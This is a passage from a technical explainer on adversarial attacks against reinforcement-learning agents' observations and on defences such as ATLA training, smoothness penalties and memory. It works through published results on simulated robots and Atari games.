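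The smoothed agents were less robust than the older attacks had suggested. On Walker2d, the largest known loss rose from 819 to 1,579, and on Ant from 880 to 1,781. Smoothing still helped a great deal on three of the robots, but on Hopper the smoothed agent lost 71% of its reward. On HalfCheetah the smoothed agent lost only 17%, but it started with about half the natural reward of the ordinary agent.

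The comparison somewhat favours the learned adversary. Each of its figures is the lowest among 100 to 200 adversaries, while Robust Sarsa had 30 attempts per agent. Picking the lowest of many averages also favours adversaries that had lucky test episodes. Such luck could easily explain the difference of 54 on the smoothed Hopper agent, but not the differences of more than 1,100 on the ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah agents. The smoothed Hopper agent's reward varied so much between episodes that its average is uncertain by more than 100.

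Even the lowest rewards measured under attack may be well above the true worst case. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Robust Sarsa attack cut a smoothed Walker2d agent's reward from 4,487 to 2,168. The 2021 table lists an agent with the same natural reward, but there Robust Sarsa cut the reward only to 3,808 and the learned adversary cut it to 2,908. The two papers may have tested different agents or tuned the attack differently. If the agent was the same, none of the 100 to 200 learned adversaries lowered its reward as much as Robust Sarsa had in 2020.

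The results don't show which kind of weakness the adversary exploits. It is trained only on the outcome of its false observations, and a low reward could mean either that the network misread the state or that the policy had no safe response to the false observation.

### What a black-box attacker still needs

To train the adversary, the attacker needs the true state at every step, control over what the agent observes, the agent's reward or some other measure of the damage, and many practice episodes with the agent.

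Zhang and colleagues trained their ordinary Hopper agents for 2 million steps. If an adversary needs as many steps, training it on a robot would take 4.4 hours at 0.008 seconds per step. Training 100 to 200 adversaries one after another would take 18 to 37 days, plus the time needed to pick up the robot after each fall. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider who wants to attack a robot already in use. A developer testing an agent before release can avoid it by using a simulator, which can run much faster and where nothing breaks.

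An outsider could train the adversary on a copy of the agent, then use the adversary to attack the original. Once trained, the adversary no longer needs rewards or practice episodes, but the attacker still has to see the true state and replace the agent's observation at every step.

Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, objects that attackers generally have no access to the training environment, and that even with access, learning the best perturbations could take too long. On this view, a learned adversary is an unrealistic model of an attacker. It can still be a good test, since a developer who wants to know the worst case has no reason to limit it to what today's attackers can do.

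### Attacks without the environment

An attacker who can't run the target may still be able to listen to it. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which returns the actions. The attacker can alter the images but may be able to read only some of the other signals. They trained a different substitute network for each case:

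- With the actions, the attacker trains an *imitator* to predict what the agent will do.
- With the rewards but not the actions, the attacker trains an *assessor* to predict the agent's future reward.
- With the observations alone, the attacker trains a *psychic* to predict the next frame.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested transfer attacks from these substitutes on DQN and PPO agents that played Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They first trained the target agents to tolerate noise, because ordinary agents did badly even under small random noise. Any remaining damage would then come from the direction of the perturbation and not just its size.

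The imitator did about as much damage as a second agent trained in the same environment, even though the imitator's architecture differed from the target's. Assessors usually needed a larger budget to match the imitator. Psychics were usually weaker, but in Breakout the psychic was about as effective as the imitator. The previous frame and the agent's action determine almost all movement in Breakout, so a network that predicts the next frame also has to predict the agent's action. An attacker can therefore harm an agent without knowing the agent's goal or even which actions it can take.

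Training a substitute from recordings of the agent still takes a lot of data. The training settings imply that each substitute learned from about five million recorded steps. When Zhang and colleagues tried the imitator on robots, they used at most 100,000 steps from 100 episodes. Their transfer attack did no more damage than random noise on the ordinary Hopper agent, but far more damage than noise on HalfCheetah.

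Some recent attacks need even less access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that access to observations alone is more plausible than access to both observations and actions. It presents one attack on teams of agents that uses only their observations, and another for an attacker who can perturb the observations but can't read them.

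Wang takes a different route and assumes that the attacker has the policy network but not the environment. Someone who downloads a published agent might be in this position. The attack is greedy, meaning that it tries to do as much damage as possible at each step separately. Ideally, it would choose the change δ within the budget that minimises

Σₐ π(a|s+δ) Q(s,a)

but the attacker doesn't know Q. Wang therefore assumes that the policy is optimal among policies with a given amount of randomness. In that case π(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/μ) for some positive μ, so the logarithm of an action's probability can stand in for its value. The attack then maximises

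−Σₐ π(a|s+δ) log π(a|s)

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. One permitted change turns these into 20%, 70% and 10%, and another into 30%, 10% and 60%. The formula gives 1.43 for the first change and 1.65 for the second. Wang's attack selects the second because it makes the agent's least likely action the most likely. The attack that Huang and colleagues used in 2017 is designed only to make the best action less likely, so it would select the first.

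The assumption about the policy is strong, because training can push the probabilities of a slightly slow action and a fatal one to the same value near zero, and the formula then treats the two as equally harmful. Like Robust Sarsa, the attack is also short-sighted, because Q(s,a) ignores later attacks.

Wang tested the attack on PPO agents for three Atari games, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 and taking seven gradient steps per frame. The attack cut the average score of ordinary agents from 99 to −6 in Boxing, from 2,836 to 63 in Space Invaders and from 4,387 to 542 in Carnival, while random noise had almost no effect. A simpler attack, which only raises the probability of the agent's least likely action, did slightly more damage in Boxing and Carnival. Wang's attack was the strongest tested in 8 of the 12 combinations of game and training method. Wang did not compare it with Robust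 Sarsa or a learned adversary, so the results don't show how much less damage an attacker does by being greedy.

Wang also used the attack for defence, by having agents collect all their training experience under it. The resulting agents scored 98 in Boxing, 2,558 in Space Invaders and 4,506 in Carnival under the same attack. Their scores without an attack fell slightly in the first two games and rose in Carnival. Adversarial training of DQN agents on Atari had produced much worse results in earlier work. But apart from random noise, the other attacks in the test were also greedy and took the same seven gradient steps, so the agents never faced an attacker that had learned to exploit them over a whole episode.

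## How ATLA trains the agent and the adversary in turn

Two years before Wang's agents learned to play Atari games under attack, a similar defence had failed badly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. In 2020 they trained PPO agents on three robots while a critic attack falsified the observations, at either half of the training steps or all of them. Each cell gives the natural reward followed by the lowest reward under five attacks:

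| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Attacked on half the steps | Attacked on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 6 → 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | −113 → −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 141 → 113 |

A Hopper robot that only stands still collects about 1,000, so an agent that earns 174 has not even learned to stay upright.

DQN agents learned to play when an attacker altered half of their training frames, but this training did not make them more robust. In Pong they scored 10 without an attack and −21, the lowest possible score, under one. Attacks also cut their scores from 25 to 0 in Freeway and from 22,944 to 14 in RoadRunner. Behzadan and Munir, who had proposed this training in 2017, reported a better result for Pong, where it raised the score under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a loss.

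### Weak attacks and unstable learning

One suspected cause is that the attacks used in training were too weak. On PPO agents, the critic attack may provoke only a harmless response. Agents that learn Q(s,a) allow a better-aimed attack, but the version other researchers published in 2018 used a faulty gradient, which partly measured how bad the false state looked instead of how bad the agent's action would be in the true state. All these attacks also depend on the critic, which is inaccurate early in training.

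In a 2021 retest by Zhang and colleagues, training against a weak attack left some agents more vulnerable to stronger attacks. This time the critic-trained Hopper agent learned the task, earning 2,755 without an attack. Robust Sarsa cut its reward to 1,219, compared with 794 for an ordinary agent, which suggests that the training had helped. But a learned adversary cut it to 291, compared with 636 for the ordinary agent. On Walker2d the critic-trained agent's lowest reward was also below the ordinary agent's (733 against 1,086), while on Ant and HalfCheetah it was higher.

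The 2020 agents may never have learned to hop because the attacks made learning unstable. Weak attacks, the other suspected cause, do not explain this failure. The agent gathers its own data, so if an attack makes the robot fall after half a second, the next batch of experience contains many falls and almost no hopping. The attack also changes whenever the agent's critic does.

This instability can be avoided. Critic-based training produced working agents in 2021, and Wang's agents learned even with every observation under attack. For Atari, Zhang and colleagues mainly blame the network, and they suggest that penalising sharp changes in its output works better than training it on altered frames.

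### One round of training

ATLA replaces the critic attack with a learned adversary, which it trains alongside the agent. Researchers had trained agents against learned opponents before. In 2017, for example, Pinto and colleagues used an opponent that acts directly on the robot's environment, whereas ATLA's adversary can change only what the agent observes.

Both networks start untrained. Each round then has four steps:

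1. With the adversary's weights frozen, the agent acts under attack and the algorithm records a batch of experience.
2. PPO updates the agent on this batch.
3. With the agent's weights frozen, the updated agent acts under attack again and the algorithm records a new batch.
4. PPO updates the adversary on the new batch.

The adversary needs its own batch because PPO learns from current behaviour, and the agent has just changed. The two batches record different sides of the same interaction:

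| | Agent's batch | Adversary's batch |
|---|---|---|
| Input | False observation ŝ | True state s |
| Choice | Torques a | Proposed change Δ, before clipping |
| Reward | r | −r |
| Next input | Next false observation ŝ′ | Next true state s′ |

In the earlier Hopper example, the adversary's batch held the true reading of 0.40 and a reward of −2.8. For the same step, the agent's batch would contain the false reading of 0.475, the torques and a reward of 2.8. If the adversary lowered the next true reading of 0.43 by the full budget, the agent's next input would be 0.355.

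The agent always receives the true reward. *SAJA* (2025), which includes ATLA among its defences for teams of agents, uses the same arrangement, with the adversary receiving the negative of the team's reward.

Training an adversary against a finished agent is a special case of ATLA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in the notes to their published code that setting the agent's learning rate to zero means only the adversary changes.

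### Why the agent must learn from the false observation

Zhang and colleagues found that training the agent's policy and its advantage estimates on the true state instead of the perturbed one gave worse results, although the true state is available from the simulator during training and would be easy to store in the agent's batch.

The earlier trap example, in which the adversary reports cell D whether the agent is in C or D, shows why. With the true cells in the batch, the agent would learn the ordinary optimal table, which the adversary already defeats. When the batch holds the reported cells instead, the agent learns that going right after a report of D sometimes leads into the trap. This lowers the average value of going right, so the detour upwards may become the better choice.

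PPO's formula also requires the false observation. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio

ρ = π_new(a|ŝ) / π_old(a|ŝ)

which shows how much the update has changed the probability of that action. The agent drew the action from π_old(·|ŝ). Putting s in place of ŝ would compare the action's probabilities for an observation that the agent never received.

### Adding memory

Memory can help an agent against a fixed adversary, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version of ATLA with a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent network. An LSTM carries a set of internal numbers from one time step to the next. Its learned weights determine how much of these numbers to keep at each step, what to add from the new observation and how much to output.

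The policy then depends on the history

h_t = {ŝ₀, a₀, ŝ₁, a₁, …, ŝ_t}

and PPO maximises the average over all recorded steps of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − c, 1 + c) A_t ), where ρ_t = π_new(a_t|h_t) / π_old(a_t|h_t)

A_t is the advantage, which a second LSTM helps to estimate, and c is 0.2 in the group's 2020 settings. Suppose an action had an advantage of 2 and the update has made it 50% more likely. The first term is then 1.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller term, so making the action even more likely would not increase the objective. For an agent without memory, ŝ_t replaces h_t in the formula.

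Training backpropagates through at most 100 time steps of past observations, or 0.8 seconds for Hopper. This is long enough to compare a reported height with the movement that should have led to it. If the torso's reported height jumps while its reported speed is close to zero, at least one of the readings must be false. A network that sees only one observation at a time cannot make this comparison.

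The LSTM has one layer of 64 units, but its internal connections give it about 34,000 weights for Hopper, compared with about 5,000 for the feedforward network. A difference between the two kinds of agent could therefore come partly from size. Separating the effect of size from that of architecture would require testing a feedforward network with as many weights.

An agent with memory also calls for an adversary with memory. The proof that the best adversary needs no memory assumes that the agent has none. If the agent's response depends on earlier observations, the true state alone no longer determines the effect of a false observation. Zhang and colleagues therefore used LSTM adversaries to test their LSTM agents.

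### Adding a smoothness penalty

Training against the adversary does not directly limit how sharply the network's output can change between neighbouring observations. The adversary tries only one false observation per step, so in a state with 111 readings, such as Ant's, it can explore only a tiny part of B(s). The network may therefore still have a fault after training simply because the adversary never found it.

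The most elaborate version of ATLA therefore adds a penalty similar to the one in SA-PPO. Convex relaxation would take too much computation for an LSTM, so Zhang and colleagues used the noisy gradient search, with two steps instead of SA-PPO's ten. A search this short can easily miss the worst observation. They set the penalty's weight κ to 0.3 for Hopper and Walker2d, 0.1 for Ant and 0.03 for HalfCheetah.

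The penalty requires the gradients of the agent's network, so only the adversary's part of the training uses the agent as a black box. A developer can compute these gradients because they have the weights.

### Settings

Zhang and colleagues used one agent update and one adversary update per round in all their experiments and did not tune this ratio. Each update consists of many small changes to the weights. With the Hopper and Walker2d settings they reused from their 2020 experiments, PPO goes through each batch of 2,048 steps ten times in groups of 64, which makes 320 changes.

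ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and for 10 million on Ant. At 2,048 steps per batch, 5 million steps make about 2,400 batches. If that total covers both the agent and the adversary, each gets about 1,200 updates. Ordinary PPO agents trained for 2 million steps on the three smaller tasks, but Zhang and colleagues report that training them for longer slightly improved their performance without an attack and did not help them against strong attacks.

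Most of the agent's settings were the same as for ordinary PPO. The main exception was the *entropy bonus*, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions random. For one torque with a bell curve of width σ, the entropy is

½ log(2πeσ²)

so the bonus discourages the agent from narrowing its curves too early. Ordinary agents had no bonus. ATLA agents usually needed one, with a weight of up to 0.01 on Hopper, because learning under attack is harder and an agent that settles on its first tolerable gait may never find a robust one. In tests the agents did not draw their torques at random but used the centre of each curve.

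The adversary's learning rate varied much more. It ranged from a fifth of the agent's for feedforward agents on Ant to ten times the agent's for LSTM agents trained without the penalty on Hopper. The learning rate also controls how quickly the adversary adapts to the agent, so giving each one update in turn does not by itself balance their training. A developer with a new task would have to search for this balance again.

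The budget B(s) needs similar care. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies ATLA to agents in CityLearn, a simulator for managing the energy use of buildings. It treats B(s) as a training setting, which must be large enough for the adversary to do real harm but small enough for the agent to keep learning. An attacker after deployment is not bound by the second limit, so the agent may face a larger budget than the one that suits training.

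ATLA requires more training because the adversary needs its own experience. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that learning an adversary can be harder than learning the original task and take more samples. Because results vary between runs, Zhang and colleagues advise training each setup at least ten times and reporting the median agent. Their own 21 runs on Hopper total 105 million training steps, or about ten days of simulated time.

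### Progress during training

To see how robustness develops, Zhang and colleagues saved the agents with both memory and penalty at five stages and attacked each with Robust Sarsa. The cells give natural reward followed by reward under that attack, averaged over 50 episodes:

| Share of training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,440 → 716 | 989 → 882 | 2,634 → 216 | 4,525 → 3,986 |
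| 40% | 1,161 → 631 | 3,506 → 1,744 | 4,532 → 1,903 | 5,567 → 3,986 |
| 60% | 3,013 → 1,089 | 2,203 → 739 | 5,007 → 3,040 | 5,955 → 4,911 |
| 80% | 3,569 → 3,181 | 3,803 → 2,550 | 5,127 → 3,040 | 5,956 → 4,571 |
| 100% | 3,291 → 2,244 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,393 → 4,136 | 6,300 → 4,806 |

All four agents were more robust at the end than at the first stage. The Hopper agent learned to hop well long before it became robust. After a fifth of the training, it already performed about as well without an attack as it would at the end, but the Robust Sarsa attack still cut its reward by almost 80%.

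The improvement was not steady. The Walker2d agent's attack reward more than halved between 40% and 60% of training, and the Hopper agent's fell from 3,181 to 2,244 in the last fifth. The Hopper drop is about seven times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of test episodes can't explain it, but the attack has to learn its own value estimate and may have worked better on one agent than on the other. A developer who stopped at a fixed number of steps could therefore miss the most robust agent, and finding the best stage would mean attacking every saved copy. Two pairs of neighbouring attack rewards, for Ant and HalfCheetah, are identical down to their standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

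### Whether the alternation settles

The aim of the training is an agent whose reward under its own worst adversary is as high as possible:

max over π of min over ν of J(π∘ν)

In each round, however, the agent improves only against that round's adversary, and the algorithm does not require it to stay robust against earlier ones.

The three-state example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each side trains until it has found a perfect answer to the other. The agent starts with the best policy for true observations, which moves on when the report is S1 and stays when it is S2 or S3:

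| Turn | What the training produces | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Reports S2 in S1, and S1 in S2 and S3 | 0 |
| Agent | Stays on a report of S1, moves on at S2 | 100 |
| Adversary | Reports S1 in S1, and S2 in S2 and S3 | 0 |
| Agent | Moves on at a report of S1, stays on S2 | 100 |

The agent is now back at its first policy, and the cycle can repeat forever. Someone who measured the agent's value only after its own turns would always see 100, but both of its policies are worth 0 against the right attacker. Choosing by a fair coin flip would guarantee a value of 50, but alternating training never reaches that policy.

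ATLA takes small steps and uses random policies, which should soften such swings, but small steps alone do not guarantee that the swings die out. In perhaps the simplest game of this kind, the agent controls a number x, the adversary controls a number y, and the agent's reward is xy. The balance point is x = y = 0, where neither can gain by changing its own number. If the two take turns taking small gradient steps, x and y circle this point without getting any closer. With neural networks, either side can also get stuck at a poor solution.

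What the agent should converge to is also less clear than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that a best policy with memory exists for a fixed distribution of starting states, but not that alternating updates find it. Their proof also covers only finite problems, and Hopper's states are continuous.

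Zhang and colleagues report that training with an adversary typically takes more steps to converge, as other researchers had found with image classifiers, but that it did "reliably converge" in all their environments. Since they ran each setup 21 times, this is reasonable evidence that the early failures, in which agents never learned to walk, are avoidable. The evidence covers four simulated robots with tuned learning rates, and it is not a proof. A reward that levels off also shows only that the agent copes with its current adversary, which may have stopped improving.

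An agent might also specialise in the kind of adversary it trained with. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) raises this objection to ATLA and proposes a different way to train the adversary. The best check is to freeze the finished agent and train new adversaries against it from scratch, as Zhang and colleagues did. For ATLA agents, however, they trained the new adversaries with PPO, like the original one, and chose learning rates between 0.3 and 3 times those used in training. These tests can reveal an agent that has learned to beat one particular opponent, but they are less likely to reveal one that has specialised in this type of opponent.

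## Network or decision rule: what the ATLA experiments show

If attacks worked only because the network misreads its inputs, smoothing the network should be enough and an adversary in training should add little. If the fault lay mainly in the decision rule, ATLA should beat smoothing even without a smoothness penalty. To find out, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with different combinations of adversary, memory and smoothing, and ran all six attacks on each of them. The cells give the natural reward followed by the lowest average reward under any attack, at the usual budgets:

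| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → −872 | 7,117 → −660 |
| SA-PPO (smoothing) | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,696 → −513 | 5,609 → −886 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
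| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

Neither prediction fits the results. Training against an adversary raised the lowest reward on every robot, by between 340 (Hopper) and 2,830 (HalfCheetah) for agents without memory, but smoothing alone raised it more on all four. The difference was largest on Ant, which has 111 readings. Under attack, the Ant agent trained with ATLA earned almost no reward without memory and 716 with it, while the agent trained with smoothing alone earned 2,511. Agents that combined adversarial training, memory and smoothing did best on all four robots.

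Memory did little for agents trained without an adversary, changing their lowest reward by between −226 and +359, but it raised the lowest reward of ATLA agents by between 248 and 1,006. This roughly fits the argument for memory, since an agent that never receives false readings in training has no reason to learn to check one against another. The larger size of the networks with memory could also account for some of the gain.

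### A mismatch between text and table

In Zhang and colleagues' table, ATLA without memory scored lower than SA-PPO on both Hopper (976 against 1,076) and Walker2d (2,213 against 2,908), although they write that it "outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d". On Walker2d, the SA-PPO agent did better under each of the six attacks. On Hopper, the ATLA agent did better only under the Robust Sarsa attack, scoring 2,329 against 1,130.

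The sentence would be true of the share of natural reward that each agent kept. ATLA without memory kept 38% on Hopper and 71% on Walker2d, compared with 29% and 65% for SA-PPO. However, the paper does not use that measure, which favours agents with lower natural reward. Zhang and colleagues have posted only one version of the preprint, from January 2021, so they have not corrected the sentence there. Their similar claim for ATLA with memory does match the table.

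### Which gaps are larger than chance

Rewards vary a lot between episodes. The SA-PPO agent's 1,076 on Hopper has a standard deviation of 791, so the average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 791/√50, or about 112. The same calculation for the other agents gives the lead of each ATLA agent over SA-PPO under its strongest attack, with the standard error of the difference in brackets:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
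|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA without memory | −100 (112) | −695 (206) | −2,478 (165) | −858 (297) |
| ATLA with memory | +148 (115) | +311 (227) | −1,795 (162) | −543 (210) |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | +696 (159) | +331 (204) | +1,254 (159) | +1,778 (85) |

A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. Both wins for ATLA with memory, on Hopper and Walker2d, are that small, as is the combined agent's lead on Walker2d. The combined agent's other three leads are well above two standard errors, as are SA-PPO's leads over both unsmoothed ATLA agents on Ant and HalfCheetah.

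These standard errors reflect only the variation between test episodes. Each row of the table describes one agent, the median of 21 training runs, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the other 20 differed from it. A second set of 21 runs could produce a noticeably different median, so even some of the gaps of three or four standard errors may not be reliable.

### What robustness costs without an attacker

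The most striking result in the table in ATLA's favour is on HalfCheetah. The SA-PPO agent earned 3,632 without an attack, about half of the ordinary agent's 7,117. The combined agent earned 4,806 under the strongest attack found, more than the SA-PPO agent earned without one.

Some of SA-PPO's loss of natural reward reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose κ, the weight of its penalty. For each robot, they tried values between 0.000001 and 1, trained 21 agents at each, and kept the value whose median agent had the highest reward under its worst attack, without considering natural reward. A smaller κ might have lowered natural reward much less while making the agents somewhat less robust.

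ATLA without memory also earned less reward than ordinary PPO when there was no attack, by between 14% on Ant and 30% on Walker2d. A cautious decision rule would have this effect. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather and the wide one is better in fog, so an agent that always expects fog will take the longer route even when the weather is clear.

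The Ant and HalfCheetah agents fit this picture, since they earned less than the ordinary agents but did so very steadily, with standard deviations of 123 and 49. The Hopper agent doesn't fit, because its natural reward of 2,559 has a standard deviation of 958, and it earned more, 3,497, when the critic attack falsified its observations. It had trained only on false observations, so accurate ones may have been too different from those it saw in training.

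When agents have memory, ATLA training sacrifices little or no reward in the absence of an attack. On Ant and HalfCheetah, ATLA agents with memory earned within 3% of what PPO agents with memory earned, and on Hopper and Walker2d they earned more. Perhaps an agent with memory can act cautiously only when the readings look inconsistent. But Zhang and colleagues searched fewer settings for PPO with memory than for ordinary PPO, and their PPO agent with memory did poorly on Walker2d even without an attack, so it was a weak baseline there.

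### Stronger smoothing on Hopper

If the network were the only weak point, a heavier smoothness penalty should eventually bring the reward under attack close to the natural reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Hopper by raising the penalty's weight, κ. None of the smoothed agents matched the ATLA agents under the strongest attack. At κ = 1, the natural reward fell to 1,436, not far above the roughly 1,000 that a robot earns by standing still. It was also below the 1,772 that the combined agent earned under attack.

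They conclude that a robust network is not always enough. That seems right for this robot and this penalty, and it is what the decision-rule view predicts. A hopping robot has to respond to its readings, so enough smoothing will remove responses it needs.

The test is weaker as evidence for training against an adversary. SA-PPO scored 1,076 at κ = 0.03, above the 976 that ATLA scored without memory. The ATLA agents that no smoothed agent could match must therefore be the ones with memory, which the smoothed agents lacked. The penalty may also have worked poorly at high κ. Where the bound from convex relaxation is loose, a large κ penalises the agent for changes that no attacker could cause.

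The Ant results support the opposite argument equally well. Neither ATLA agent without smoothing came anywhere near SA-PPO on Ant, so training against an adversary can be insufficient too. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and say that smoothing is more effective on high-dimensional robots. The reason is unclear from the Ant figures. The network may be the main weakness when there are 111 readings, or the adversary used in training may have been too weak to expose the faults in the decision rule. An adversary can certainly do great harm on Ant, since the best of 100 to 200 drove the ordinary agent's reward down to −872, but each ATLA agent trained against only one.

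### The missing control

Zhang and colleagues tested six of the eight ways to include or leave out the adversary, memory and smoothing. They did not train an agent with memory and smoothing but no adversary, or one with smoothing and an adversary but no memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues provide trained agents of the same six types on *ATLA robust RL*, the page that accompanies their code.

The gap matters because the best agents combine smoothing, memory and training against an adversary. The combined agent beat SA-PPO by 1,254 on Ant, but it had added both memory and an adversary. If a smoothed agent with memory but no adversary had also reached 3,765, the adversary would have contributed nothing.

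If memory adds as much reward to a smoothed agent as it added to an ordinary one, SA-PPO with memory would keep roughly 1,224 under attack on Hopper, 3,081 on Walker2d, 2,870 on Ant and 2,802 on HalfCheetah. Training against the adversary would then account for the remaining 548, 158, 895 and 2,004. The assumption is doubtful, though, because memory helped ATLA agents more than ordinary ones and might help smoothed agents more too.

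Even then, the combined agents would differ from the SA-PPO agents in two other ways. They trained for more than twice as many steps, except on Ant. Their penalty used the noisy gradient search, which gave more robust agents than convex relaxation in the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The nearest thing to the missing control is a retest by Nakanishi and colleagues. They compared PPO with the smoothness penalty alone to ATLA with the penalty, except on Walker2d, where their ATLA agent had no penalty. For each method they took the median agent, ran 20 episodes per attack and recorded the lowest average:

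| Robot | PPO | Smoothing alone | ATLA with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,018 → 871 | 3,617 → 1,528 | 3,484 → 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,895 → 540 | 4,323 → 281 | 3,948 → 2,359 (no smoothing) |
| Ant | 5,628 → −404 | 5,543 → 3,196 | 5,433 → 2,408 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,917 → −128 | 5,613 → 2,839 | 5,082 → 3,504 |

ATLA leads on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on the first two by less than two standard errors. On Ant, smoothing alone was clearly better, which reverses the 2021 result. The Walker2d result depends on the choice of adversaries. Nakanishi and colleagues trained some with PPO and others with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. Without the soft actor-critic adversaries, the smoothed agent would lead by 3,967 to 3,284.

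The retest is also a reason to doubt that smoothing generally causes the loss SA-PPO showed on HalfCheetah. The smoothed agent in the retest earned 5,613 without an attack, only 5% less than the ordinary agent.

The retest is not a clean control, however, because Nakanishi and colleagues used networks with memory "when available in the provided code" and do not specify which methods that covers. If the smoothed agents had memory, the retest isolates the effect of training against the adversary on three of the robots, and the benefit looks modest. If they had none, the retest still cannot separate that effect from the effect of memory.

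### Attacks with and without gradients

Against ordinary and smoothed agents, the learned adversary always did the most damage. Against ATLA agents it did not. Each cell here gives the reward under Robust Sarsa, which uses the policy's gradients, followed by the reward under the best learned adversary, which uses none:

| Robot | ATLA without memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and smoothing |
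|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,329 / 976 | 1,567 / 1,224 | 2,244 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 3,367 / 2,213 | 3,219 / 3,463 | 3,239 / 3,663 |
| Ant | 842 / 33 | 1,096 / 716 | 4,136 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,170 / 2,709 | 3,458 / 2,485 | 4,806 / 5,058 |

Robust Sarsa did more harm in 4 of the 12 cases. It did so for only one of the 16 agents in the study that trained without a learned adversary, PPO with memory on Walker2d. Most of the four gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest is 424 points, for the combined agent on Walker2d, with a standard error of about 160.

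An optimal adversary would do at least as much harm as any other attack, so the learned adversaries in these cases were probably not optimal. The ATLA agents may have specialised in resisting adversaries trained with PPO. Or they may have lost their obvious weaknesses and kept a few that are hard to find by trial and error but easy to find with a gradient. Either way, a developer who tests an ATLA agent only with learned adversaries can overestimate its robustness.

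The figures on the code page have this fault. Zhang and colleagues list the combined agent's reward there under the "strongest attack" as 5,058 on HalfCheetah and 3,663 on Walker2d, but those are the results for the learned adversary. Robust Sarsa cut the rewards further, to 4,806 and 3,239, the figures in the paper. Even the weaker attacks are worth running. On Hopper, the critic attack cut the combined agent's reward to 2,073, further than Robust Sarsa did, although it did not harm the other two ATLA agents there at all.

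A second pair of attacks shows more directly how much access to the weights helps an attacker. The maximal action difference attack works on the agent's own network, and the Snooping attack runs the same search on an imitator. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, each ATLA agent's rewards under the two attacks were within about 460 points of each other, and neither attack was consistently stronger. On Ant, attacking the real network was clearly more damaging to the unsmoothed agents. It cut the reward of ATLA without memory to 1,891, compared with 2,862 using the imitator, and that of ATLA with memory to 3,903, compared with 4,455. The smoothed Ant agent scored about the same under both attacks (5,240 using the real network and 5,135 using the imitator). Perhaps an imitator reproduces the broad behaviour of an unsmoothed network but misses the sharp local features that this attack exploits.

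### Whether ATLA repairs only the decision rule

If ATLA repaired only the decision rule and the smoothness penalty only the network, each method's success would measure the weakness it targets. The maximal action difference attack offers a rough check, because it ignores reward and so comes closest of the six attacks to testing the network alone. These are the shares of natural reward that agents without memory lost to it:

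| Robot | PPO | ATLA without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 55% | 34% |
| Walker2d | 36% | 17% |
| Ant | 69% | 61% |
| HalfCheetah | 74% | 15% |

ATLA without memory had no smoothness penalty, yet it lost much less reward under attack than PPO on HalfCheetah, and less on the other robots. The torques may have changed less, which would mean that training against the adversary had smoothed the network. Or the robot may have learned a gait that tolerates wrong torques, which would be a better decision rule. The rewards alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

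The smoothing explanation is plausible because, whenever the adversary shows the agent a false observation, PPO trains it to respond with an action that suits the true state nearby. This tends to make the actions at neighbouring observations more alike. Training on attacked images had a similar effect on Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier. The effect was slight on Ant, where the adversary can explore little of the permitted set.

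The maximal action difference attack, which tries to change the agent's torques as much as possible, was a poor guide to the real weakness of PPO with memory on HalfCheetah. It reduced the agent's reward by only 15%, from 5,609 to 4,768, while a learned adversary reduced it to −886. The learned adversary did this by choosing changes to the observations for their effect over the whole episode. This favours the view that a steady network is not enough, although the first attack's gradient search may have missed larger possible changes in the torques.

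### The claim about Atari

Zhang and colleagues blame the network for the poor results of training DQN agents on attacked Atari frames. They did not test this explanation with ATLA, which they ran only on the four robots.

If training under attack fails to make an agent robust, that is only weak evidence that the network is the main weakness, since Wang's PPO agents later learned to withstand greedy attacks by training under a greedy attack. Successful training would not show that the decision rule had been at fault either, because the training may have fixed the network.

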